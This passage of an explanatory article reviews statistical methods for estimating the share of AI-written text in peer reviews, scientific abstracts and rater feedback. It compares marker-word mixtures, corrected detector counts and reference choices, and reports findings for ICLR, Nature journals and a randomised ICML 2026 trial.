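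In the example, 30% divided by 75% gives the true 40%. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the sample from Q, and Lee shows how much this can matter. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator gave 72.1% for the 2026 Korean abstracts. Lee then had several models write, rewrite or polish abstracts, and measured how often the marker words appeared in the output. If authors had models draft their abstracts, the implied share is 77% to 97%. If models rewrote the authors' own drafts, it is 66% to 90%, based on two of the marker words. Light polishing of the kind Lee tested could not have produced the observed vocabulary even if every author had used it.

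Writing by people who admit to using a model can be used in place of a machine-written sample. Saad and Ting found 392 astronomy papers whose authors disclosed using a model, and used them to measure how much assistance raises the rate of marker words per word of text. They estimate that 54% of papers in 2025 were assisted, with a 95% interval of 46% to 62%. The estimate reaches 80% under other assumptions about how human vocabulary would have changed. It also depends on the assumption that assisted authors use marker words at the same rate whether or not they disclose the assistance. If those who disclosed it used marker words twice as often as those who didn't, the estimate would rise by 22 percentage points. A buyer of feedback could build a similar sample by asking raters about their chatbot use without threatening their pay.

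It is often easier to produce machine-written feedback than to find feedback that is certainly human. By similar reasoning, a machine-written sample alone gives an upper bound on α of F(S)/Q(S). If a chatbot puts a stock phrase in 40% of its critiques and the phrase appears in 6% of the dataset, α is at most 15%, provided that raters used that chatbot in much the same way as it was used to produce the sample.

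### Correcting a detector's count

The one-sample approach also works with a classifier in place of words. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, train a classifier to separate examples of one known class from an unlabelled mixture, then count only the items that score as most typical of the known class. For feedback, the known class is human text. If 20% of the known human texts and 16% of the audited texts score above some threshold, the human share of the audited texts is at most 16/20, or 80%. This is exact if no model-written text scores above the threshold, which is a weaker requirement than classifying every text correctly. A very high threshold makes this condition more likely to hold but leaves few texts to count, so Garg and colleagues pick the threshold that gives the lowest upper confidence limit on the ratio of the two percentages.

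An analyst with labelled samples of both kinds can use every text the detector flags. Let d be the detection rate, the share of model-written texts that the detector flags, and f the false positive rate, the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. The flagged share c of the dataset is αd + (1 − α)f, and so

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{c - f}{d - f}$$

This is the same formula as for a single marker word, with the detector's flag in place of the word. In the earlier classify-and-count example, where the detector reported 21%, the formula gives (21.1 − 4.4) / (60 − 4.4) = 30%, which is the true share.

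The correction is only as accurate as the two rates, and when α is small, errors in the false positive rate matter far more than errors in the detection rate. Suppose a detector flags 6% of a dataset and catches 90% of model-written text. If its false positive rate is 2%, α is 4/88, or 4.5%. If the rate is 0.5%, α is 5.5/89.5, or 6.1%. Lowering the detection rate from 90% to 80%, a much larger change, raises the first estimate only from 4.5% to 5.1%.

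Measuring a low false positive rate takes a lot of human text. If the detector falsely flags 20 of 1,000 human justifications, the 95% interval for f is roughly 1.1% to 2.9%, which puts α between 3.6% and 5.5%. If the detector flags fewer texts than expected from false positives alone, the formula returns a negative α, which analysts should not round up to zero before averaging over batches.

A corrected count can be more precise than a mixture of word distributions, because a trained detector can use word order and phrasing as well as vocabulary. For 10,000 sentences with an α of 15%, a corrected count from a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, half that of the ten independent marker words in the earlier example. It also doesn't assume that words occur independently. However, the estimate depends on the detector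 making mistakes at the same rates in the audited dataset as in the labelled samples.

Liang and colleagues' tests on peer reviews give a rough idea of how often that holds. BERT's ICLR results in the earlier table imply a false positive rate of 1.1% and a detection rate of about 72%. Using those two rates to correct BERT's results for CoRL, the robotics conference, brings every estimate within 0.6 percentage points of the true value, closer than the mixture estimator came.

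On NeurIPS reviews, the same correction leaves BERT's estimate at 18% when the true share is 25%, because BERT caught only about half of the machine-written sentences. Using the ICLR results to rescale the mixture estimates in the same way brings them within about one point of the true share at both conferences. The corrected detector does better when its error rates carry over, and much worse when they don't. An auditor of preference data would have to measure those rates on feedback written for the same task.

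### Several models and prompts at once

Both the detector's error rates and the machine word table describe some particular mix of chatbots. *Beyond Via* instead fits the mix to the data. Let r be the observed frequency of word w divided by its expected frequency without language models. If source k (one model with one prompt) uses the word R times as often as people do, and supplies a share η of the text, then

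$$r_w \approx \eta_0 + \sum_k \eta_k R_{w,k}, \qquad \eta_0 + \sum_k \eta_k = 1$$

Here η₀ is the share of text written by humans, so α is 1 − η₀. A computer searches for the shares between 0 and 1 that minimize the squared differences between the two sides, summed over all the words.

The gain is clearest when models differ in how often they use a word. Suppose an older model uses a word five times as often as people and a newer one half as often, and that they wrote 5% and 20% of a dataset. The word's frequency rises by only 10%, so an analyst who knows only the older model's rate would estimate α at 2.5% when it is really 25%. A second word, which the newer model uses three times as often as people and the older one exactly as often, rises by 40%. With both models' rates for both words, the analyst can recover the right shares. In scientific abstracts, the word "together" became rarer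 after ChatGPT's release and then much more common, probably because older models use it less often than people and newer ones use it more.

*Beyond Via* had models from four companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts from 2022, using a short prompt and a long one. When the estimates were based on 2,741 common words, the estimated impact was close to zero before October 2022, and the share resembling GPT-3.5 rose and later fell. Estimates based on 126 very common words, such as "the" and "of", fluctuated more.

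The estimated share for each model is less trustworthy than the total. If two models favour the same words to the same degree, any division between them fits equally well, so only their combined share can be estimated. Classifiers in the same paper correctly identified which of four companies' models had polished an abstract only about 60% of the time, so the models overlap considerably. The classifiers also mistook about 20% or more of human abstracts for machine text, which is why the paper relies on word frequencies. Like the excess-word methods, the fit has to extrapolate human word use, and it still needs samples from every important model and prompt.

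The table compares the main estimators by what an auditor would have to supply and take on trust.

| Estimator | Needs | Returns | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two word distributions | Matching human and machine samples | Estimate of α | People used models much as the machine sample does; words occur independently |
| Excess vocabulary | Several years of human text from before chatbots | Lower bound on α, or an estimate if nearly all assisted texts contain a marker word | Human word use would have kept to its earlier trend |
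| Most human-like texts, ranked by a classifier | Matching human sample | Lower bound on α, exact if models never write such texts | The sample resembles the dataset's human part |
| Corrected detector count | Detector, plus labelled human and machine texts | Estimate of α | The detector's error rates are the same in the dataset |
| Several models and prompts | Earlier human text, plus samples from each model and prompt | Estimate of α and a rough split by model | The samples cover the models in use, and those models differ enough |

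## What shifts the estimate when the true fraction stays the same

Every estimator described so far compares the audited text with a reference. A poorly chosen reference moves the estimate just as real chatbot use would, and collecting more feedback doesn't correct the error.

### The machine reference

Two studies got very different estimates for computer-science abstracts on arXiv. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (Geng and Trotta, 2024) estimated that about 35% of the abstracts posted between October 2023 and early January 2024 were in ChatGPT's style. *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a model had written or substantially changed 17.5% of the sentences in abstracts from February 2024. Chatbot use was growing, so the later figure should have been slightly higher, but it was about half as large.

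Both teams made their machine text by giving a model real writing from before ChatGPT, but with different instructions. Geng and Trotta told GPT-3.5 to "revise the following sentences". In computer-science abstracts, this made the word "is" 14% rarer and "significant" about twice as common. Liang and colleagues had a model reduce each paragraph to an outline and then write a new paragraph from it, which keeps much less of the author's wording.

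The size of these changes matters because the estimators in effect divide the change in the audited text by the change that a model would cause. Suppose "is" has become 5% rarer in a collection of abstracts. If a model makes the word 14% rarer, the estimated share of text that a model processed is 5/14, or 36%. If a more drastic prompt makes the word 28% rarer, the estimate falls to 18%. A reference built from light revision therefore gives a higher α than one built from heavy rewriting.

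Geng and Trotta call their result an "impact" instead of a proportion and warn that it could exceed 100% with other prompts. They also tested their method on mixtures made with a different prompt, "Please rewrite the following paragraph from an academic paper". Most of those estimates were too high, probably because the new prompt changed the relevant words more.

The prompt may not explain the whole gap between 35% and 17.5%. The two teams also used different units and different methods for selecting words and fitting their models. Running one team's estimator with the other team's machine text would show how much each difference contributes.

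Liang and colleagues' study of peer reviews tested how the estimate changes when the reference text comes from a different model. They built a reference from GPT-3.5 reviews and applied it to mixtures that contained GPT-4 reviews. The estimates were too high at every level of α, by between 1.4 and 5.4 percentage points. A true α of 10% came out as 14.7% for ICLR, 15.3% for NeurIPS and 13.1% for CoRL. On the real reviews for ICLR 2024, replacing the GPT-4 reference with the GPT-3.5 one raised the estimate from 10.6% to 16.3%. About two points of that increase also appear in reviews written before ChatGPT, so chatbot use did not cause them. The rest is probably because GPT-4 uses many of the words typical of GPT-3.5 even more often than GPT-3.5 does.

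More recent models use some of the best-known marker words less often. *Beyond Via* reports that newer models have abandoned "delve" and "intricate", and that GPT-5 nano lacks the other tested models' strong preference for "furthermore". Some marker words have also become less common in published writing. According to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), "delve" was nearly absent from papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and declined sharply in 2025. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, found the same rise and fall for a group of well-known marker words.

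*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) found that some marker words became rarer between 2024 and 2025 while others kept spreading. The largest increase was for "underscore" and its variants, which had become up to 29 times as common.

An outdated reference can make growing chatbot use look like a decline. The earlier marker word appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of model sentences, so when α is 15%, it appears in 3.2% of the dataset's sentences. If raters switch to a newer chatbot that uses the word in only 4% of its sentences, and α doubles to 30%, the word appears in 2.6% of the dataset's sentences. An auditor who still uses the old rate of 10% would report that α had fallen from 15% to 7.5%.

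Lee's study of Korean abstracts suggests that a reference goes out of date with each generation of models, whichever company makes them. The style words that the five models added to abstracts depended more on a model's year than on its provider. OpenAI's 2024 model used the verb for "contribute" in 77% of its abstracts, and a model trained in Korea and released in December 2024 used it in 72%. Lee notes that five models are too few to prove the pattern, but warns that a list of marker words frozen in 2024 would undercount AI use in 2026.

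The words that models avoid vary more between companies. The plain Korean verb for "look into" appeared in 11% of real abstracts in 2026. OpenAI's 2026 model used it in 4% of its abstracts, and Anthropic's Claude used it in 18%. With Claude as the only machine reference, even an α of 100% would give an expected rate of 18%, which is still above the observed 11%.

### How much help counts as model-written

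The machine reference also determines how much help counts as model writing. Geng and Trotta's reference consists of abstracts revised by GPT-3.5, so an abstract that an author asked a model to revise counts fully toward α. With a reference made from outlines, the same revision would count for less. The two teams' estimates may therefore differ partly because they measure different behaviour.

Liang and colleagues tested how AI proofreading and outline expansion affect the estimate for peer reviews. The table gives the estimates as percentages of sentences, and includes the result for fully AI-generated reviews for comparison.

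| Conference | Human reviews | Same reviews, all proofread | 25% expanded from outlines | 25% wholly generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 20.6 | 24.1 |
| CoRL 2022 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 20.5 | 23.2 |

Proofreading every review raised the estimate by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. A later study, *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that proofreading added about one point.

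On ICLR, reviews that a model expanded from notes raised the estimate nearly as much as wholly generated reviews did. On the other two conferences, they raised it about 85% as much. This fits how the team built the reference, since a model asked to turn notes into paragraphs chooses most of the words itself.

Much of what raters might do falls between these two extremes, such as asking a chatbot to make a paragraph clearer or more professional. Each critique edited this way would count as some fraction of a model-written one, depending on the prompt. If a heavy edit counts as a third, an estimate of 10% could mean that a chatbot wrote 10% of the critiques outright or heavily edited 30% of them. A buyer who wants human opinions may be much more worried by the first case.

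### The human reference

An error in the human word rates can do even more damage when the auditor relies on rare words. In the earlier formula, (q − p)/(m − p), where p, m and q are a marker word's rates in human, model and audited text, a small error in p changes the estimate at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat{\alpha}}{dp} = -\,\frac{1-\hat{\alpha}}{m-p}$$

An error in p shifts the estimate more when the human and model rates are closer together. The earlier marker word appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of model sentences and 3.2% of the dataset's sentences, which gives an estimate of 15%. If raters actually use the word in 3% of their sentences, the correct estimate is 0.2/7, or about 3%. If they use it in 1%, it is 2.2/9, or about 24%. In this example, an error of one percentage point in the human rate moves α by about ten points.

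A common word is less sensitive to a one-point error. Changing the expected rate of "these" in Holzwarth and colleagues' biomedical abstracts from 33% to 34% moves the lower bound on α by only about one point. But one point is a much smaller fraction of the rate of "these" than of the rate of a word that appears in 2% of sentences. Using a common word doesn't help when drift changes the rates of all words in proportion. If both human rates should have been a tenth higher, the estimate from the rare word falls by about two points and the bound from "these" by about four.

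Human word rates differ considerably between groups of writers. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao sorted English-language journal papers into 234 groups, one for each combination of 18 countries or regions and 13 fields. They took up to 2,000 papers from 2020 for each group and had GPT-4o mini turn each abstract into an outline and then back into prose. They built the pooled and group-specific word tables from these texts.

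The pooled tables gave an average α of 4.4% for papers from 2021, which predate ChatGPT, across groups with enough papers, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. α was below 1% in mathematics and physics. It was 17% in economics and management, and also in arts, humanities and education. The country average was between 0% and 1% for Russia and about 9% for the United States.

To check whether chance could explain such differences, Wu and Yao shuffled the abstracts among the groups 300 times and re-estimated α each time. The shuffled estimates were roughly normally distributed around 3.5%. They lacked the long tail of high values in the real data, so that tail reflects real differences in how groups write. For the 20 words most typical of machine text, about 80% of the variation between groups was between countries within a field, and about 20% was between fields.

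Using each group's own tables reduced the standard deviation from 5.2 points to 1.6, which fixed most of the unfair comparison between groups. The estimates were still biased upward, with an average between 4% and 5%. Wu and Yao consider a small positive baseline natural because human writing contains some of the words that models favour. That explanation is not fully convincing, since the human tables already include those words at their human rates. A well-specified estimator with thousands of abstracts should return something closer to zero.

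The pooled tables also distorted the estimates for 2025, when many authors did use chatbots. Compared with the group-specific tables, they overestimated use most in the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries, and underestimated it in Russia, Brazil, Japan and Eastern Europe. They also overestimated use in economics, psychology, the humanities and computer science, and underestimated it in mathematics, physics and biomedicine. Wu and Yao measured these errors relative to the average group, so the results don't show whether the overall level is right.

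The direction may seem surprising, because AI detectors are better known for wrongly flagging people who write in a second language. But many marker words, such as "exacerbating" and "invaluable", belong to a fairly advanced English vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues, who give these two examples, found that before 2023 such words were much rarer in biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from countries where most people are. By 2025 the two rates were nearly the same.

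A company that recruits raters in new countries can see its estimate change even if nobody changes how they use chatbots. Suppose one table covers all raters and, as in Wu and Yao's 2021 data, purely human text gives an estimate of 9% for American writers and 1% for Russian ones. If Americans write 80% of the feedback and Russians write the rest, the estimate for a dataset with no AI text is about 7.4%. If the company then hires more people in Russia and the American share drops to 20%, the estimate drops to about 2.6%. The data would look cleaner after this change, and the opposite change would look like a rise in cheating. Liang and colleagues give a similar warning about peer review, where the share of non-native speakers among reviewers may change over time.

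Separate tables for each group would remove most of this error, but they need a lot of human text. Holzwarth and colleagues' abstracts have a median length of 255 words, and 2,000 abstracts of that length contain about 510,000 words. To match that for one group of raters, a buyer would need 17,000 justifications of 30 words each. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 raters came from 77 countries and regions, and most countries could not have supplied nearly that much.

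### Human writing that changes by itself

Even a perfectly matched human reference goes out of date if people change how they write. Some people who read a lot of chatbot text pick up its vocabulary. Geng and Trotta note that an author who has used ChatGPT for other work may still sound like it when writing an abstract without it, and Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that model vocabulary has spread into speech. These changes raise the estimate. If raters who never use a chatbot begin to use the marker word in 2.5% of their sentences instead of 2%, an auditor with the old table will report an α of 6% for a dataset that contains no model text.

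Some people avoid words that have become known as signs of AI, which lowers the estimate. Suppose a word's rate is 10% in AI text and falls from 2% to 1% in human text. If the true α is 10%, the word appears in 1.9% of the dataset. That is below the old human rate, so an estimate that still uses the old rate is zero.

People who use chatbots can edit out the telltale words before they submit the text. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may be better at noticing and removing these words. If so, estimates for native and non-native raters would differ even if both groups used chatbots equally often. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that models had helped with 37% of 2025 biomedical papers from mainly native-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere. Some of that gap could reflect better editing by native speakers rather than less use of chatbots.

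It is hard to measure how common avoidance is, because newer models have dropped some of the same words. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 reports by psychology undergraduates in the United Kingdom. Eight words associated with ChatGPT became much more common in the reports between 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025. The students may have been hiding their use of AI or using a newer model. The change in models is better established, because anyone can prompt a new model and count its words, while the evidence for avoidance is mostly indirect.

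In Colando and colleagues' study of 1,619 statistics reports, students' style became more like that of both language models and professional statisticians between 2021 and 2025. Chatbots probably caused much of this change, but because the two styles overlap, a company could raise its estimated α just by training raters to write more formally.

Editing may also help explain differences between online communities. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. The use of 56 marker words rose by about 29% relative to comparable ordinary words on the third of sites where people edited the fewest answers after posting, but did not rise on the third with the most editing. The pattern followed how often people edited their own answers, and it held even among answers that nobody had edited. Liu therefore cannot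 say whether people on the sites with more editing used chatbots less or whether their habit of careful editing removed the evidence. A feedback company whose raters polish their text before submitting it would face the same uncertainty.

Holzwarth and colleagues do not know whether adoption or avoidance has the larger effect. They believe both effects are smaller and slower than that of direct chatbot use, which seems reasonable for the first years after ChatGPT's release. This assumption becomes less safe each year, because their estimates for 2025 already depend on extending trends that end in 2022.

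### Clean baselines and fresher references

The simplest check is to run the estimator on text that certainly contains no model writing and see how far the result is from zero. For NeurIPS peer reviews, Liang and colleagues got between 1.4% and 1.9% in each year from 2019 to 2022. This stability makes it unlikely that ordinary changes in reviewers' vocabulary caused the jump to 9.1% in 2023.

Subtracting the baseline can make the estimate less accurate. In their 2025 study of papers, Liang and colleagues estimated that models had modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer-science abstracts by September 2024, or about 19% after subtracting the method's false positive rate. But the method tends to overestimate only when α is low. On the ICLR mixture with a true α of 25%, the estimate was 23.3%, and subtracting the 1.6% baseline lowers it to 21.7%, further from the true value. A correction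 fitted to mixtures at several known levels of α avoids this problem.

You can also learn almost nothing about the machine reference from a good clean baseline. Geng and Trotta's estimates stayed around zero until 2023, and Liang and colleagues got 2.3% for computer-science abstracts in November 2022. Both methods passed the test and then produced estimates of 35% and 17.5%, respectively. If the audited text matches the human table, the estimate is near zero whichever chatbot and prompt supplied the machine text, so that choice only starts to matter once the audited text contains model writing.

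The baseline must also come from the right writers. Human text produces an average estimate of 4.4% across all fields but 17% in economics, so an auditor of economics papers who used the average would set the baseline too low. A baseline from 2022 also cannot show how people write in 2026. To get recent text, a buyer could pay some raters to write justifications under supervision, without access to a chatbot. This would capture new habits, including avoidance, as long as the supervised raters resemble the others and write as they normally would.

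When no recent human text is available, a comparison with ordinary words is a partial substitute. Liu compared the marker list with 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had similar frequencies before 2023. The marker list rose about 14% above its earlier trend, while the highest comparison list rose about 7%. Chance drift is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though it could explain part of it. This check would miss a change that affects only the marker words, such as people copying or avoiding them.

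The machine reference is easier to keep current, because an auditor can generate new text whenever a new model comes out. For preference data, this text should cover the chatbots that raters are likely to use, with several prompts that ask for different amounts of help. The auditor still has to guess which chatbots and prompts the raters chose. Reporting the estimate under each plausible reference shows how much it depends on that guess. The difference was about 17 points in the studies by Geng and Trotta and by Liang and colleagues, while the 95% interval around a single estimate in this kind of study is often a point or two wide.

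Less noticeable features may also remain useful for longer than famous marker words. Geng and Trotta include words that models use less than people do, such as "is" and "are", which few authors would think to put back into a chatbot's draft. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* found that the shift toward denser word choice and a wider vocabulary did not reverse when the use of "delve" declined. But to estimate α from such a shift, an auditor needs to know how people would write today without chatbots and how much each kind of chatbot help changes the text.

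## What the estimates found in peer reviews

Researchers have applied these estimators to peer reviews more than to any other kind of collected human judgement. Published figures now cover every ICLR conference from 2022 to 2026, but they measure different things.

### The first conferences after ChatGPT

Liang and colleagues' mixture estimates for the first reviews written after ChatGPT's release are now mainly of historical interest. At ICLR, sentence-level α rose from 1.6% for the 2023 conference, whose reviewers did not have ChatGPT, to 10.6% for 2024. Between 2022 and 2023, it rose from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL.

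The team's tests on mixtures with a known share of AI text allow a rough correction of these estimates. The 10.6% estimate for ICLR corresponds to a true share of about 10%, the 9.1% for NeurIPS to about 8%, and the 6.5% for CoRL to about 5%. All of these figures depend on the assumption that reviewers used something like the GPT-4 prompt used to generate the machine reference.

The highest estimate, 16.9%, was for EMNLP 2023, a conference on natural language processing. Liang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that specialists in language technology knew about chatbots earlier than most people. But they had no EMNLP reviews from before ChatGPT, so they could not check what estimate their word tables would give for that conference's reviews if people had written them all. A baseline of several percentage points for purely human text, like those Wu and Yao found for journal papers in some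 fields, would account for part of the difference between EMNLP and the other conferences.

For 15 journals in the Nature portfolio, the estimate did not rise significantly after ChatGPT's release.

A sentence-level α of 10.6% could mean that a chatbot wrote all of one review in ten, or about three sentences of every review. Liang and colleagues do not believe that many reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews. Reviewers who wrote outlines and had ChatGPT expand them could also produce the same estimate.

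### Which reviews had the highest estimates

Liang and colleagues also divided the reviews into groups and estimated α for each group. The estimate was slightly but consistently higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. It was also higher for reviewers who rated their own confidence at 2 or less out of 5, and for those who posted few replies in the discussion after the reviews. Reviews containing "et al.", which usually means the reviewer cited other work, had lower estimates.

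The team also compared reviews by how similar they were to the other reviews of the same paper. They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings for each paper. They then pooled the reviews closest to their paper's average into one group and those farthest from it into another. The group of closest reviews had the higher α.

These patterns are only associations, because reviewers chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. They are all consistent with hurried reviewers handing the job to one, but there are other possible explanations. Liang and colleagues note that people inclined to use ChatGPT might have cited few sources anyway. Reviewers who have taken on too many papers may have little time to write reviews or answer authors, so their workload could explain both why they used a chatbot and why they didn't reply.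 It is also unclear whether unsure reviewers turned to a chatbot for help or using one made reviewers less sure of the result.

The groups may also differ in the words they use when writing without AI, as people in different countries and fields do. If unsure reviewers, or those who rely on stock praise, have always used more marker words, the estimates for them would be higher even if none of them used a chatbot. An analyst can test for this by comparing the same groups in reviews from before ChatGPT.

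### ICLR from 2024 to 2026

*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) used classify and count to follow two venues over several years. For each venue, Shen and Wang trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and on imitations written by a DeepSeek model. They then applied it unchanged to later reviews, sampling about 2,000 a year from ICLR. The detector flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews for ICLR 2022, none for 2023, 7.3% for 2024, and 20.0% for 2025.

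The near-zero results for 2022 and 2023 make it unlikely that false positives explain the rise. The detection rate is much less certain. The detector made no mistakes on the 2021 reviews, but all the machine-written text there came from one model and one prompt. It may detect reviews from some chatbots more easily than from others, so part of the increase could reflect a change in which chatbots reviewers used. Shen and Wang think their figures understate AI assistance because the detector mostly picks up reviews with little human editing.

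At *Nature Communications*, a Nature portfolio journal, the flagged share was zero in 2022, 0.3% in 2023, 1.7% in 2024 and 12.3% in 2025. The steepest increase came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' earlier finding for Nature journals, which Shen and Wang believe was based only on reviews from before 2024. The 2025 figure comes from 50 flagged reviews out of 406, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 16%.

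Sharma and colleagues got a higher figure for ICLR 2025. They ran the mixture estimator on each review separately and found that 26.7% of reviews had an α above 15%, almost double the share a year earlier. This figure is a count of flagged reviews, so the method is closer to classify and count than to a pooled mixture estimate, even though the scores come from word distributions. The figure is probably higher than the share of reviews written entirely by AI, because four model-written sentences in a 26-sentence review are enough to pass the threshold, and estimates for single documents tend to be too high on human text. On the same measure, 3.3% of papers were AI-assisted, as were up to 49% of metareviews, in which senior reviewers called area chairs explain the final decision.

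Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, classified all the reviews for ICLR 2026 (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). Its EditLens model sorts texts into five classes, from fully human through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. The model classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews.

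Emi also ran EditLens on reviews from 2022. It marked about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited and none as fully generated, so false alarms on human text would explain almost none of the 21%. But a test on reviews written without AI can't show how often EditLens misclassifies a human review heavily polished with AI as fully generated. That error matters because ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar.

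*Nature* covered the story under the headline "Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI". According to Shen and Wang's summary, the article's figures came from Pangram, so it is not a second measurement.

The conference organisers were more cautious. In *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, they said they would use detectors only to select reviews for people to check. Reviewers would face penalties for false claims or invented references, whether or not a model had written them. According to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, ICLR then ran two detectors on all the reviews, more than 75,000, and told area chairs which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The retrospective calls the accuracy of such detectors "far from perfect" and doesn't give the number of flagged reviews, so it neither confirms nor contradicts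 Pangram's count.

### Machine sentences and machine opinions

A different detector found far fewer fully AI-generated reviews at the same conference. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sem-Detect* that a review's authorship depends on who made its judgements as well as who wrote its sentences. Their detector, also called Sem-Detect, breaks a review into individual claims and compares them with the claims in three AI-written reviews of the same paper. Different models tend to raise the same points about a paper, while human reviewers raise more unusual ones. A classifier combines this comparison with ordinary measures of style and labels each review as human, human but refined by AI, or AI-generated.

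Duarte and colleagues ran EditLens and Sem-Detect on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. EditLens classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, 32% as refined and 44% as human. Sem-Detect classified 5% as AI-generated, 61% as refined and 34% as human.

Sem-Detect's known errors explain some of the disagreement. On test reviews, it labelled 35% of purely human reviews as refined and recognised only 64% as human. The 34% of reviews it labelled human could therefore represent a true human share of up to 53%, higher than EditLens's figure. The gap in the AI-generated class is harder to explain this way. Sem-Detect caught 91% of AI-generated reviews when they came from models in its training data, and 65% when both the models and the prompts were new. Correcting for the lower rate would raise its AI-generated share from 5% to about 8%, only a third of what EditLens found.

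Much of the remaining difference may come from what the two methods measure. If a reviewer gives a chatbot four specific objections and asks it to write the review, the text will look machine-written, so EditLens may classify it as AI-generated. Sem-Detect will probably classify it as refined because the objections are unusual. Someone paying for human judgement would prefer Sem-Detect's definition. However, Sem-Detect may miss a fully generated review if a newer model or an unusual prompt led the chatbot to make uncommon points.

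The table lists the post-ChatGPT figures for ICLR.

| ICLR conference | Share | What the share counts | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.6% | Sentences a model wrote or substantially changed | Mixture estimate | Liang and colleagues |
| 2024 | 7.3% | Reviews flagged as AI-generated | Classify and count | Shen and Wang |
| 2025 | 20.0% | Reviews flagged as AI-generated | Classify and count | Shen and Wang |
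| 2025 | 26.7% | Reviews with an α above 15% | Mixture estimate for each review, then a count | Sharma and colleagues |
| 2026 | 21% | Reviews flagged as fully AI-generated | Classify and count | Emi |
| 2026, sample | 24% | Reviews flagged as AI-generated | Classify and count (EditLens) | Duarte and colleagues |
| 2026, sample | 5% | Reviews flagged as AI-generated | Classify and count (Sem-Detect) | Duarte and colleagues |

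Only comparisons between estimates from the same method give much evidence about growth. Shen and Wang's estimate nearly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 conferences, and Sharma and colleagues' estimate nearly doubled. No method in the table covers both 2025 and 2026, so the small rise from 20% to 21% isn't evidence that growth has stopped.

### The ICML 2026 trial

Nobody knows the true share for any of these conferences. The closest thing to a check is a randomised trial that Kim, Deng and colleagues ran with the organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). The conference had 17,886 reviewers and two policies. One banned language models throughout the review process, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to evaluate a paper or draft a review.

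Kim and colleagues ran samples of the reviews through Pangram's detector, which classified each one as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. Papers weren't assigned to the two policies fully at random, because authors could insist on the ban. For a cleaner comparison, the organisers randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who would accept either. In samples of 500 reviews from each of these groups, the detector classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy.

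The random assignment makes the gap of 12.8 percentage points more informative than either group's level. If human reviewers have started to sound like chatbots, or if the detector makes mistakes on human text, both groups should be affected equally. Correcting for detector errors means dividing the gap by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. This divisor can't be more than one, so the real difference in reviews with model text should be at least as large as the observed one. Allowing for chance, the gap before this correction could be anywhere from about 7 to 19 points. This reasoning fails if reviewers under the ban hid their use of AI more carefully, because the detection rate would then be lower in that group.

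The trial therefore shows that the detector responds to real differences in AI use, but not whether its estimated levels are right. Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey provides a comparison. Among respondents who knew their policy, 22.5% of the 732 under the ban and 91.5% of the 425 under the permissive policy said they had used a language model. The detector's figures imply that about 48% of reviews for papers under the ban, and 63% of those under the permissive policy, contained AI text. Reported use was lower than the detector's figure under the ban and higher under the permissive policy.

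Two things can explain the gap under the permissive policy. Two-thirds of all the reviewers who reported using a model had used it to understand the paper, which may leave no trace in the review. The survey also counts reviewers instead of reviews, so someone who used a model for only one of four reviews still counts as a user.

The gap under the ban is harder to explain because the survey counted reviewers and the detector counted reviews. If reviewers write similar numbers of reviews, the share of reviewers who used a model at least once can't be smaller than the share of reviews that contain model text. Either the survey missed many users or the detector wrongly flagged many reviews.

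The survey probably missed some AI use. It was voluntary, and it excluded the 1% to 2% of reviewers whom the organisers had caught breaking the policy. Top-rated reviewers made up 41% of respondents, compared with 25% of all reviewers, though adjusting for this raised reported use only from 22.5% to 23.3%. Reviewers who had broken the policy may also have been reluctant to say so, even anonymously.

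Detector errors alone are a less convincing explanation. If only 22.5% of reviews under the ban involved a model, Pangram would have to misclassify about a third of the human reviews to reach 48%. Emi reported an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for EditLens on reviews from 2022. Human writing may have changed since then, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. Use under the ban was therefore probably well above 22.5%. The share of reviews that broke the rules may still have been below 48%, because the policy made an exception for inadvertent AI use in tools such as grammar checkers.

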